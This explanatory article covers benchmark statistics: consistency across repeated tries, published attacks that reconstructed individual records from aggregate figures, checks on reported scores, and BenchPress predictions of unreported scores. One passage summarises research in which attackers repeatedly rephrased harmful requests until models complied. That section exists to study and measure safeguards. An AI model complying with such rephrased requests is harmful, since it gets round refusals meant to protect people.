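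*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) includes the figures needed for this calculation. Models attempted 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 tries per task. Claude Opus 5 scored 66.50% with a standard error across tasks of 1.91 points, and Kimi-K3 scored 57.37% with a standard error of 1.55 points. The formula gives a variance across tasks of about 0.18 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.12 for Kimi-K3. The largest possible variances at those average scores are 0.22 and 0.24. Claude Opus 5 therefore passes or fails most tasks nearly every time, while Kimi-K3 more often passes a task on one try and fails it on another. The measured rates of passing all 20 tries are consistent with this, at 47.53% for Claude Opus 5 and 17.60% for Kimi-K3.

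The same figures imply a pass@2 of about 70% for both models, so a customer who can check the result and retry once would see almost no difference between them, despite the nine-point gap on a single try. If the customer needs two successes in a row, the rates would be about 63% and 44%.

This calculation fails if the reader is wrong about how the testers computed the error bar. Some testers pool all the tries as if each were a separate item, which produces an error that again depends only on the average and the number of tries. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) simulates 20 tasks with 20 tries each and gets a standard error of 7.3 points from the tasks' separate pass rates, but 2.5 points by pooling. A reader who put a pooled error into the formula for V would get exactly zero and wrongly conclude that all the items were equally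 hard. Errors adjusted for related questions would instead make V too large. Miller found that this adjustment tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

Some papers instead report the standard deviation (SD) of the score between complete runs of the same test. The spread can also be calculated from this, using V = s(1 − s) − n × SD². *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) uses ten runs of 500 tasks. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the SD, so a true V of 0.15 could easily come out as 0.10 or 0.19. The paper also notes that many studies report pass@1 from a single run. The formula can't be used for those studies, because a single run gives no SD between runs.

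### Averages that hide inconsistency

When k equals the number of tries, pass@k is the share of items passed at least once, and the all-k rate is the share passed every time. Li and colleagues report that Qwen3.8-27B passed 51.70% of single tries, passed 89.35% of the tasks at least once in 20 tries, and passed 10.93% every time. So it always passed about 11% of the tasks, never passed another 11%, and passed the remaining 78% only some of the time. The single-try average would also be about 52% if the model had always passed about half of the tasks and never passed the rest.

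Milletarì and Kundu compared this model with a version trained further on tasks of the same kind. The further training raised the single-try score by about nine points and also raised the all-k rates, but pass@20 hardly changed. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve occasionally. Someone who saw only the single-try scores might have mistaken the gain for new ability. On the 104 banking tasks, the average rose by 14.5 points even though the observed pass rate fell on 28 tasks, with some of those declines probably due to chance. Such declines can't be identified from the distributions of p before and after training, because they don't track individual tasks.

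Models with high scores can also fail easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people typically solve in about a minute, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form 136 families, each with four variants of the same task. The best five models passed 96% to 98% of prompts on a single try, but they passed an average of only 86% of families when passing a family required passing all four variants on four tries each.

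Most of this drop comes from requiring success on four different prompts, not from changes between runs. Requiring four successes on the same prompt still leaves the five models at 94% to 97.5%. A model that always failed the same 3% of prompts, scattered at random, and always passed the others would pass only about 89% of the families. GPT-6.2 Astra is close to this case. Its pass@1 is 97.8%, its pass@4 is 97.9% and its all-4 rate is 97.5%, so p is near 0 or 1 for almost every prompt.

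Weaker models are much less consistent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite has a pass@1 of 68.7%, a pass@4 of 83.6% and an all-4 rate of 52.6%. If every prompt had been equally hard for it, pass@4 would have been 99.0% and the all-4 rate 22.3%. If it had either always passed or always failed each prompt, both would have been 68.7%.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that a lack of ability rarely explains leading models' failures, since these models pass nearly every family at least once. But passing once means only one success in 16 tries over four different prompts. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six of its tries, which looks more like a missing ability than an occasional slip. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The failure rates also don't apply to easy questions in general, because the team kept only prompts that had made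 at least one model in a test panel fail. People given one try at the original version of each task got 91% right, but nobody measured how consistent people are across the variants.

### Many tries and the hardest items

Researchers sometimes let a model try each item thousands of times to see how pass@k grows. If each try at an item has a fixed chance p above zero of succeeding, the chance that all k tries fail shrinks exponentially with k. Averaged over a whole test, the chance of failure often shrinks much more slowly, roughly in proportion to k⁻ᵇ for some constant b. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this pattern requires many items with very small p. The share of items with p below a small threshold x has to be proportional to xᵇ. If b is 0.3, making the threshold ten times smaller only halves the number of items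 below it.

They found such distributions for small Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, and for several leading models on 159 harmful requests that attackers repeatedly rephrased. For the harmful requests, "success" means the model complied. A slowly rising curve therefore suggests that the model refuses many requests almost every time but not always, and a single-try refusal rate would barely reflect the exceptions. Llama 3 8B showed no such pattern, because attackers got it to comply with every request within the allowed number of tries.

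These inferences become much weaker when the curve extends beyond the number of tries actually made. Singh and Singh used published results with 10,000 tries per problem to calculate what someone with only 16 tries per problem could have known about the failure rate after 1,000 tries. For Llama-3-70B on mathematics problems, any rate from 0.003% to 7.6% was compatible with the data. The rate calculated from all 10,000 tries was 3.1%. With 64 tries per problem, the range narrowed to between 3.1% and 3.2%. Both ranges assume an unlimited number of problems, so a real test would leave more uncertainty.

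Researchers often fill the gap by assuming that p follows a smooth curve called a beta distribution, as *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) does. For Llama-3-70B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singh and Singh found that the failure rate after 1,000 tries was at least 85 times the forecast based on this assumption. Nearly all the remaining failures came from one problem out of 127, which the model had solved 13 times in 10,000 tries.

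## Attacks that recovered individual records from real published figures

Scores from repeated runs show how many items a model always fails, but not which ones. In other fields, researchers have used aggregate figures to recover individual records, including bank loans, census entries and the answer key of a machine-learning contest. Most of these researchers had far more figures than a model release contains, or could choose which figures they received.

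### Bank loans behind a noisy query system

Diffix, a commercial system from Aircloak, lets analysts request counts from a private database and adds random noise to each answer. In 2017 and 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 to anyone who could extract individual records. Two teams succeeded. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019) describes one of the attacks.

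The attackers targeted a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. They already knew the client number for each loan and wanted to find out which loans had the status "C". Someone who has a benchmark's questions and wants to find out which ones a model failed faces the same problem.

The attack needed counts over random groups of clients, which Cohen and Nissim selected by doing arithmetic on the client numbers. Naming the clients one by one would have made the answers useless, because Diffix adds more noise when a query has more conditions. A query might double each client number, raise the result to the power 0.7, and count the loans for which a particular digit of the final number was divisible by 5. By varying the multiplier, power, digit and divisor, they got 3,500 groups that were close enough to random.

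The noise had a standard deviation of 4. Cohen and Nissim used a linear program to find the values with the smallest total discrepancy from the counts. The program found the correct status for all 73 loans in one range of client numbers, and for every loan in three other ranges, which contained 110, 130 and 142 loans. Aircloak had supplied complete copies of the data, so the researchers could check every answer, and the company verified the attack.

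Noise of 4 gives a group of about 36 loans little protection, because the errors in 3,500 separate answers largely cancel out. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the typical error in each loan's estimated value would be about 2 × 4 / √3,500, or 0.14. Rounding to 0 or 1 gives the wrong answer only when the error exceeds 0.5. The number of loans doesn't appear in this formula, and in Cohen and Nissim's simulations the size of the dataset made little difference, while the number of queries mattered much more. With 100 records and the same noise, average accuracy passed 95% at 1,150 queries and 99% at 2,050.

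They also simulated an attacker who didn't know the client numbers. Out of 100 possible numbers, 12 belonged to real clients. The attack found 11 of them and had no false positives.

Run-to-run noise in benchmark scores would cancel out in a similar way if a developer published thousands of scores, each from a new run on a different random group of items. Reconstruction would then recover each item's pass rate rather than its mark on a single run.

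### The 2010 US census

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them about single census blocks, which have about 50 residents on average when populated. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023), Abowd, Adams and colleagues, working for the Bureau itself, used 34 of the 180 sets of public tables to reconstruct the block, sex, age, race and ethnicity of all 308.7 million people.

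Some census blocks can be reconstructed with almost no calculation. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table lists the resident's race as White, another shows a man aged 25 to 29, and a third lists his ethnicity as non-Hispanic. Together, the three tables give his full record.

A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. Published tables list everyone's sex and age group, and show that 4 residents were White, 12 were Black and none were Hispanic. Another table shows that the White residents were a man aged 67 to 69, a woman aged 55 to 59 and two women aged 70 to 74. Only one set of 16 records fits all of these counts.

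For the whole country, the team wrote each published count as an equation and used a computer to search for whole-number solutions. They then calculated how much two solutions for the same block could differ, which can be verified without the confidential file. In 70% of populated blocks, home to 97 million people, only one solution existed, so the reconstruction had to match the Bureau's file exactly, with ages in 38 groups. Nationally, at most 20.1% of records could be wrong.

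The method works because the tables contain nearly 800 independent counts for each block, or about 16 per resident. Using only 32 of the 34 sets of tables reduced the share of blocks with a single solution from 70% to 65%, and the number of people in those blocks by 14.3 million.

A benchmark reader could calculate the same kind of limit without knowing the true marks. Suppose a model failed 24 of the 246 questions in one MMLU subject. Two correctness vectors that fit this score could differ on 48 questions, or 20%. That is close to the census figure, but it is also the largest difference possible with 24 failures, so the score gives no information about which questions the model failed.

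Official trade statistics have also exposed individual records. *A novel reconstruction attack on foreign-trade official statistics* (2022) identified with certainty 28 transactions in the Brazilian city of Ouro Branco, worth $24.6 million in total.

### The dispute over the census result

The Bureau cited its early results as a reason to add calibrated noise to the 2020 census, and some users of census data objected. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would assign different identities to the records. The Bureau based its claim to have identified 179 million people on only one of these reconstructions.

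The limits that Abowd and colleagues calculated rebut much of this objection. Many reconstructions may exist, but for 97 million people they all agree on the variables in the tables. The objection still has some force for exact ages and for the other 30% of blocks, which hold more than two thirds of the population. Even a perfect reconstruction recovers only the file used to compute the tables. The Bureau had already swapped some households between areas in that file, so a record can differ from what the household reported.

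Another objection was that the attack did little better than a simple guess. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* points out that anyone can predict a person's race from the majority in the block and argues that census data are meant to allow such inferences.

Abowd and colleagues tested what an attacker would learn about named people. They matched the reconstructed records to lists of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, then compared the inferred race and ethnicity with the real census responses. With accurate lists, the reconstruction was right for 77.9% of the people it matched, and guessing the most common race and ethnicity in the block was right for 76.6%. With commercial lists from around 2010, guessing was right more often than the reconstruction, at 45.9% against 41.2%.

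The difference is much larger for people who don't resemble their neighbours. Abowd and colleagues looked at the 3.4 million residents of the exactly reconstructed blocks who were the only person of their sex and age group in their block, and whose race or ethnicity was not the most common one there. The majority guess is always wrong for these people, but the reconstruction was 95% accurate.

Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of benchmark reconstructions too, because someone who guessed that a strong model passed every item would be right about most items but identify none of its failures. A fair test of any reconstruction is how many failures it identifies.

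### A small, fixed set of counts

A reader of a model release has few figures and can't ask for more. Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye study an attacker in this position in *Automated Privacy Risk Estimation of Limited Fixed Aggregate Statistics* (2026). They took groups of about 450 people from census data and released one count for every four people, choosing the counts at random from tables such as sex by age or ethnicity by race. The attacker knew a target's sex, age and race, and that nobody else in the group shared that combination, and had to work out whether the target was Hispanic. The researchers had replaced everyone's real ethnicity with one chosen by coin flip, so the attacker could infer it only from the counts.

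Their attack, DeSIA, starts with a solver, which finds one set of records that fits every count and then looks for another that also fits but in which the target has a different ethnicity. If there isn't one, the counts prove the target's ethnicity.

If both values are possible, DeSIA estimates which is more likely. The attacker uses a separate dataset of similar people to create 20,000 artificial groups that include the target, with random ethnicities. The attacker then computes the released counts for each group and trains a simple statistical model to predict the target's ethnicity from those counts.

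When the attacker allowed one false alarm per 1,000 non-Hispanic people, DeSIA correctly identified 14% of the Hispanic people. In a population with 1,000 of each, that would be 140 correct identifications and one mistake. The earlier reconstruction methods identified almost nobody at this false-alarm rate. When the attacker had no separate dataset and had to generate artificial people from the counts alone, DeSIA still identified 10%.

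DeSIA exposes some people almost completely from a small set of counts, but it is much less accurate for the average person. Given one Hispanic and one non-Hispanic person, it rates the Hispanic person as more likely to be Hispanic 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 64% for the best earlier method.

The method carries over easily to benchmarks. Each item has public labels, such as its subject and difficulty, and a hidden result, which is whether the model passed or failed it. For any item, a reader can use a solver to look for a set of pass/fail results across the whole benchmark that fits all the published scores and includes a pass on that item, and then for one that includes a fail. If no set with a fail exists, the model must have passed the item, and if no set with a pass exists, it must have failed.

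But published scores are much sparser than the counts in this experiment. At one score for every four items, MMLU would have about 3,500 scores, while a developer who reports every subject publishes 57. When Mao and colleagues released fewer counts, the attack became less accurate overall, though it still identified some people with high confidence at every level they tried.

Replacing the real ethnicities with coin flips also removed a major source of information. An attacker with a similar dataset could predict the real ethnicities almost perfectly without seeing any counts. The equivalent for a benchmark would be predicting a model's marks from other models' results.

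### Recovering a contest's answer key

Machine-learning contests often let competitors submit predictions for a hidden test set and see their score before the deadline. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, used these scores to recover every answer in a Kaggle contest. Competitors sorted 512 cervical scans into three categories and could submit up to five times a day.

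The contest used log-loss. The penalty for each image is minus the logarithm of the probability a competitor gave to the correct category, and the score is the average penalty. Suppose a competitor's probabilities give a penalty of 2, 1 or 0.7 for one image, depending on which category is correct, and a penalty of 8, 4 or 0.02 for a second image. If the average penalty is 3, the two penalties add up to 6. The only pair with that sum is 2 and 4, so the score reveals the correct category for both images.

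Whitehill applied this idea to six images at a time. Six images have 3⁶ = 729 possible combinations of categories, and Whitehill found probabilities that gave each combination a different score. Whitehill assigned equal probabilities for the three categories to all the images still to be tested, so they added a known amount to the score. With seven images, some scores were too close to tell apart.

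After 98 rounds, Whitehill had recovered all 512 labels, and a perfect log-loss of 0.00000 confirmed that they were right. Whitehill ranked fourth out of 848 competitors in the first stage without training a classifier. The final ranking used a larger test set, and Whitehill fell to 225th.

Accuracy scores would have revealed much less. Accuracy on six images can take only seven values, because each image counts the same. With log-loss, the competitor can give each image a different weight, so a single score can identify the labels of all six.

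An earlier attack used another common score, the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the share of pairs of one positive and one negative item in which the positive item gets the higher prediction. Whitehill (2015), in *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests*, gives an example of four items with predictions of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. If the AUC is 0.75, the first and third items must be positive and the other two negative.

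A single AUC can also reveal some labels on a larger test. Suppose a competitor knows that 55 of 100 items are positive and gets an AUC of 0.985. If any of the 7 items with the lowest predictions were positive, too many pairs would be in the wrong order for such a high score, so all 7 must be negative. By the same reasoning, the 17 items with the highest predictions must be positive, so the competitor knows 24 labels for certain.

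The other labels are harder to find. Whitehill proved that for any AUC strictly between 0 and 1, there are test sizes at which the number of labelings that fit it grows exponentially. But *How Does Knowledge of the AUC Constrain the Set of Possible Ground-truth* (2017) found that, up to a certain size, a larger test can sometimes have fewer such labelings.

### Known answers and hidden predictions

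Whitehill knew the predictions and wanted to recover the answer key. A benchmark reader often has the answer key, which is public for tests such as MMLU, and wants to recover the model's answers. For accuracy, the mathematics is the same in both cases, because an item counts as correct when the prediction matches the label.

But Whitehill could submit 98 sets of predictions against the same answer key. To copy the attack, someone reading benchmark scores would have to grade one set of model answers against many altered answer keys, which is possible only if they already have the model's answers.

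Other scores reveal less when the model's outputs, rather than the labels, are hidden. A published log-loss is hard to decode without the probabilities behind it. If a developer reports an AUC of 0.985 for a filter tested on 55 harmful and 45 harmless prompts, the reader can conclude that the 17 prompts the filter rated most dangerous were all harmful, but can't tell which prompts they were because the ratings are hidden.

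### Reconstructing a table of errors

Readers can often recover totals for different kinds of error, even when they can't recover single results. These totals appear in a confusion matrix, a table of four counts: positive items classified correctly and incorrectly, and the same for negative items. Papers usually leave it out and report percentages calculated from it.

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 requests, some harmful and some harmless. The model should refuse the harmful ones and answer the rest. The developer reports an accuracy of 78%, a sensitivity of 75% (the share of harmful requests the model refused) and a specificity of 80% (the share of harmless requests it answered), all rounded to whole percentages. The report doesn't give the number of harmful requests. Only three tables fit:

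| Harmful requests | Refused | Answered | Harmless requests | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 27 | 9 | 64 | 51 | 13 |
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| 44 | 33 | 11 | 56 | 45 | 11 |

If the developer had reported 75.0% and 80.0%, only the middle row would fit. The reader would then know that the model answered exactly 10 harmful requests, but not which ones. About 10²¹ correctness vectors fit that row, which is still a sixth as many as fit the accuracy alone.

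Some combinations of scores cannot come from a single test. If the test had 40 harmful requests, the reported sensitivity and specificity could only mean 30 correct decisions on harmful requests and 48 on harmless ones. An accuracy of 79% would then have to be a mistake, or the scores would have to come from different tests.

Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, automated this check for 20 common scores. Their program tries every possible number of correctly classified positive items. For each one, it calculates the range of numbers of correctly classified negative items that would produce each reported score, allowing for rounding, and looks for a whole number that lies in all the ranges. In one example with 1,000 positive and 6,000 negative items, three scores given to four decimal places leave two possible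 tables, which differ by a single item. If the accuracy is changed from 0.6801 to 0.6811, no table fits all three scores.

Kovács and Fazekas (2023) released the checks as free software, *mlscorecheck*. Averages over several test sets are harder to check because each set has its own table. For these, the program uses integer programming, as the census team did, but it can handle only four of the 20 scores this way.

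An earlier tool, DConfusion, recovers some features of the confusion matrix in studies that predict software faults. Fazekas and Kovács say it can raise false alarms because it doesn't account properly for rounding and averaging. When their own program finds a contradiction, either the scores or the description of the test must be wrong.

They applied their method to more than 100 papers on finding blood vessels in images of the retina, where each pixel is an item. Most of the papers ranked algorithms using scores that weren't comparable, even though they used the same test images. Some papers counted only the pixels inside the photograph's circular field of view, while others also counted the dark pixels outside it, which are easy to classify and raise the accuracy.

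Another team had reimplemented the methods of 11 papers on predicting premature birth to show that the papers' results were too optimistic. Kovács and Fazekas say their software can detect the error behind those results from the published scores alone, which would save much of that work.

### The number of figures per record

The attacks varied widely in how many figures they used for each hidden record:

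| Source of the figures | Figures | Hidden records | Figures per record | Who chose the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffix, smallest range of loans | 3,500 | 73 | 48 | The attackers |
| 2010 census | 5.0 billion | 308.7 million | 16 | The Census Bureau |
| DeSIA experiment | About 110 | About 450 | 0.25 | Chance, from census tables |
| Kaggle contest | 98 | 512 | 0.19 | The attacker |
| MMLU scores by subject, for comparison | 57 | 14,042 | 0.004 | The developer |

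Whitehill needed so few scores because each one could distinguish 729 combinations. The attacker in the DeSIA experiment could confidently identify only a minority of people, and an MMLU reader has about one-sixtieth as many figures per item as that attacker had.

None of these studies recovered a language model's results on individual items from published scores alone, and it isn't clear that anyone has. An attempt would be most likely to succeed on a small test whose developer reports results in many narrow categories, where scores of 0% and 100% are more common.

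## Predicting a model's unreported scores from its reported ones

When a model's published scores don't determine a missing one, a reader can estimate it from patterns in other models' scores. BenchPress, a method by Zeng and Papailiopoulos, can estimate missing scores such as the OSWorld 2.0 entry in OpenAI's comparison table, but it can't recover results on individual test items. Its estimates describe a typical model with the same published scores, so they are least useful for a model that is unusual in a way those scores don't show.

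### The score matrix

BenchPress learns from a score matrix, a table with models as rows, benchmarks as columns and published scores in the cells. Zeng and Papailiopoulos began with a few recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and collected scores from the models' launch posts, system cards and technical reports. These documents also list scores for competing models, so they added those models and collected their documents too, repeating the process until they found no new models. They filled some of the remaining gaps with scores from public leaderboards.

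By May 2026 the table had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 7.6% of the cells contained a score. The researchers merged near-duplicate benchmarks, because a model's score on one version of a test would make its score on another easy to predict. They then dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with scores from fewer than 8 models. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. The 2,604 remaining scores average 31 per model.

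About four in five of these scores come from AI companies' own publications. Testers used different prompts, reasoning settings and grading software, and changing the software alone can move a score by more than five points. Even someone who understood a model's abilities perfectly could therefore not predict its published scores exactly.

### Two numbers for each model

A table has low rank if a few numbers for each row and each column are enough to generate every cell. In a table of rank 2, each model has two numbers, a₁ and a₂, each benchmark has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and every score equals a₁w₁ + a₂w₂. Suppose scores are measured from each benchmark's average, and a model scores 1.5 on a benchmark with weights (1, 1) and 0.5 on one with weights (1, −1). Then a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.5, so the model's score on a third benchmark with weights (0.8, −0.4) must be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Two known scores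 would determine the other 131 in the same way. Real tables fit this pattern only approximately, so a predictor needs more than two scores to average out the noise.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos give two kinds of evidence that their matrix behaves as if it had rank 2. First, they hid some scores and predicted them with a standard method that lets the user set the rank, and the error was lowest at rank 2. On the transformed scale that BenchPress uses, rank 2 was still best when they removed the 17 newest models and predicted each one from older models and two thirds of its own scores. Second, in blocks of the matrix with no missing scores, two factors explained between 91% and 98% of the variation among models.

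The blocks are small, however. The block with the most benchmarks has 13 but covers only six models, and the block with the most models has 42 but covers only four benchmarks. Two factors explain much of the variation in any table this small, roughly 60% to 70% even when the scores are random and unrelated. The actual figures are clearly higher, so the pattern is genuine, but they aren't enough to determine how many factors lie behind all 133 benchmarks.

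Some other tables need more than two factors. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) found that explaining 90% of the variance takes 8 factors for 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards and 6 for 56 tests of text-embedding models, but only 2 for the 57 subjects of MMLU. The best number of factors for prediction also depends on how much data there is. Adding a third factor requires estimating another number for each of the 84 models and each of the 133 benchmarks. If there are too few scores to estimate those numbers well, including the factor makes predictions worse, even if the factor is real.

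The first factor is close to a general latent ability. All 133 benchmarks have weights of the same sign on it, so a model that does better on one tends to do better on the rest. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 rank highest on this factor, and Llama 3.2 1B ranks lowest. In the blocks of the score table with no missing scores, it alone explains 78% to 90% of the variation. The second factor separates coding and long documents from web search and competition mathematics. It has little to do with overall strength, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, ranks above GPT-5.5 on it.

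### How BenchPress estimates a score

1. BenchPress converts each percentage s to log(s / (100 − s)), called the logit. Scores near 0% and 100% tend to bunch together, and the logit spreads them out. The step from 90% to 99% becomes slightly larger than the step from 50% to 90%.
2. It standardises each benchmark by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A value of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average model on that benchmark.
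3. It takes the average of the model's known standardised scores as a first estimate for every missing one. This average is the model's offset. The formula also has an offset for each benchmark, but standardising has already reduced it to zero.
4. It adds a rank-2 correction, u₁v₁ + u₂v₂, where the u's belong to the model and the v's to the benchmark. The correction captures which kinds of test suit the model. To find these numbers, the program holds the v's fixed while it fits the u's, then does the reverse, and repeats. A penalty on large values limits how far it fits noise, and it averages the results from ten random starting points.
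5. It reverses the standardising and the logit to get back to a percentage.

In an invented example, a benchmark has a mean logit of 0.85, which corresponds to 70%, and a standard deviation of 0.8. A model that averages one standard deviation above the mean on other benchmarks gets a first estimate of 0.85 + 0.8 = 1.65, or 84%. If the correction for this kind of test is −0.25 standard deviations, the estimate falls to 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.45, or 81%.

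Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared 84 combinations of score transformation and prediction method. A few regression methods had slightly smaller percentage errors than BenchPress. But BenchPress estimates every cell, while those methods left about a fifth of the cells blank because too few models had the scores the methods needed.

### Accuracy on hidden scores

In the main test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores at random and used BenchPress to predict them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with an error of 10.0 points from guessing each benchmark's average after the same transformation, which uses no information about the model. When two models differed by at least five points on a benchmark, a leaderboard completed with BenchPress's estimates ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time. On a larger matrix from August 2026, with 129 models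 and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points.

The median error is a poor guide to large misses. BenchPress needs an interval about 27 points wide to contain the true score 90% of the time. For an estimate of 70%, that interval would run from about 56% to 84%, a range that covers very different models. Some estimates are much more accurate than others, and the researchers trained a second predictor to identify them. Among the fifth of estimates it rated most reliable, the median error was 1.8 points.

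Estimates are more accurate for benchmarks with scores from many models, and for models whose scores closely follow those of another model in the table. Removing all other models from the same developer did not clearly increase the errors, so BenchPress apparently relies more on similar patterns of scores than on models having the same developer.

Every score hidden in this test had been published. If developers tend to leave out poor results, the unpublished scores will be lower than BenchPress predicts, and the test couldn't detect this even with more data from the same sources.

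### Revealed scores that count as perfect predictions

Predicting scores for a new release is harder, because the model wasn't already in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos simulated this for 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each model, they trained BenchPress only on older models, revealed one, five or ten of the new model's scores at random, and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

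These figures exaggerate the improvement because the median counts each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has 25 scores in the matrix, so after ten are revealed, ten of its 25 errors are zero. The median is the 13th smallest error, which is the third smallest of the 15 real prediction errors. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores, so its median after ten are revealed is the smallest of its 11 real prediction errors.

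| Model | Scores in the matrix | Zeros after ten revealed | Error after one | After five | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 48% | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23 | 43% | 10.6 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 15% | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 13% | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

The two models with few scores seem to become almost perfectly predictable, while the two with many scores, where the zeros matter less, still have errors of four to six points. If we assume a common shape for the errors, such as a bell curve, we can estimate the median error on the predicted scores alone. Across the 27 models, it is roughly 9.5 points after one score, 6 after five and 5 to 6 after ten. The first five scores therefore help a great deal, but the next five probably add little.

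The main test hides half of each model's scores and counts errors only on those, so it doesn't have this problem. Its 4.6-point error is the most trustworthy of the headline figures, but it applies to models with about 15 known scores.

### Choosing five benchmarks

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked which few benchmarks a tester should run to predict the rest. They started with none and repeatedly added whichever benchmark reduced the error most. The first five were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam, a rating from the programming site Codeforces, MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). With these five, the median error across the matrix was 3.93 points. With five cheap benchmarks instead, it was 4.55.

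Here too, known scores count as zero error. Five benchmarks for 84 models make up at most 16% of the 2,604 scores, so including them lowers the reported error less than it does for the new models, but the median error on the predicted scores alone could still be about 5 points.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also used the same scores to choose the five benchmarks and to measure the error. Among 133 candidates, some will look informative by luck, and a search for the lowest error tends to pick those. They acknowledge that the result does not estimate how well the same five would work on other models.

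Smola ran the missing check on an earlier version of the BenchPress matrix, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks. Smola used nine tenths of the models to choose five benchmarks, then used those five to predict the remaining models' scores on the other benchmarks. Accuracy was measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than each benchmark's average. The selection rule that Smola recommends reached 0.05 and five random benchmarks reached 0.12, a difference well within chance. Correlations estimated from a sparse table can also be misleading. For another selection rule, the correlations among the training models implied an R² of 0.76, but its five benchmarks reached −0.09 on the held-out models.

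On a complete table of MMLU subject scores for 5,452 models, five subjects predicted the other 52 with an R² of 0.92. Scores on similar tests are redundant, but the published scores for frontier models have too many gaps to show reliably which benchmarks can replace which.

Smola's result doesn't directly contradict the median error of 4.6 points. Smola used a simpler linear predictor, and many held-out models had published only some of the five chosen scores, which left less to predict from. R² also depends on squared errors, so a few large misses can outweigh many good predictions, whereas a median ignores them. BenchPress can give a rough idea of a typical missing score, but large misses matter to anyone who needs to rule out a surprise on a particular benchmark.

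### A language model as forecaster

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also had GPT-5.5 predict the hidden scores. The prompt included the target model's known scores and five similar models as examples, each with its score on the target benchmark. When the prompt used the real names of models and benchmarks, the median error was 3.50 points, clearly lower than BenchPress's 4.63 on the same cells. When labels such as "Benchmark A" replaced the names, the median error rose to 4.70.

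Without model and benchmark names, GPT-5.5 did no better than a formula that needs only the table. The names could help in two ways. GPT-5.5 may have general knowledge about them, such as that a benchmark is unusually hard or that a model was built for coding. It may also have memorised some of the hidden scores, since all of them were already public. Only general knowledge would help predict a score that nobody has published, and the experiment doesn't separate it from memorisation. A fairer test would use models released after GPT-5.5's training data ends.

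### A general model for filling tables

In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network called MatrixFormer to fill gaps in any table of numbers. The training data consisted of more than a million artificial tables, some of low rank and some with more complicated structure, and included no benchmark scores. The same network predicts film ratings and missing laboratory measurements.

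Saha and colleagues tested MatrixFormer on the same older matrix of 83 models and 49 benchmarks, holding out whole models and then revealing their scores on up to 15 chosen benchmarks. Its root-mean-square error was 0.91 standard deviations, compared with 1.18 for Smola's linear predictor, which did about as well as guessing the averages. MatrixFormer's squared error was therefore about 41% lower, so the older matrix contains usable patterns that the linear predictor missed. But an error of 0.91 standard deviations is still large compared with the differences between models. Saha and colleagues did not compare MatrixFormer with BenchPress's prediction method, so it is unclear which is better. On the complete MMLU table, the linear predictor was slightly more accurate than MatrixFormer, which suggests that a more flexible method helps mainly when a table has many missing scores.

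### Typical models and unusual ones

For any score that BenchPress predicts, the true value can be written as

actual score = predicted score + error.

BenchPress predicts a model's unreported scores using only its known scores and the scores of other models. If two models have the same published scores, they get the same predictions on every other benchmark, even if their abilities differ. BenchPress estimates how a typical model with those scores would perform, so anything unusual about a particular model becomes prediction error.

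Suppose two developers release models with identical scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The second developer has also trained its model heavily on breaking into computer systems and hasn't published a result on CyberGym, a test that involves real software vulnerabilities. BenchPress might predict a CyberGym score of 40% for both models. If the first would actually score 41% and the second 75%, the prediction misses 35 points of hidden capability in the second. A reader can't detect that error without running the test. More data on other models might sharpen the 40% estimate, but it wouldn't reveal the difference between these two.

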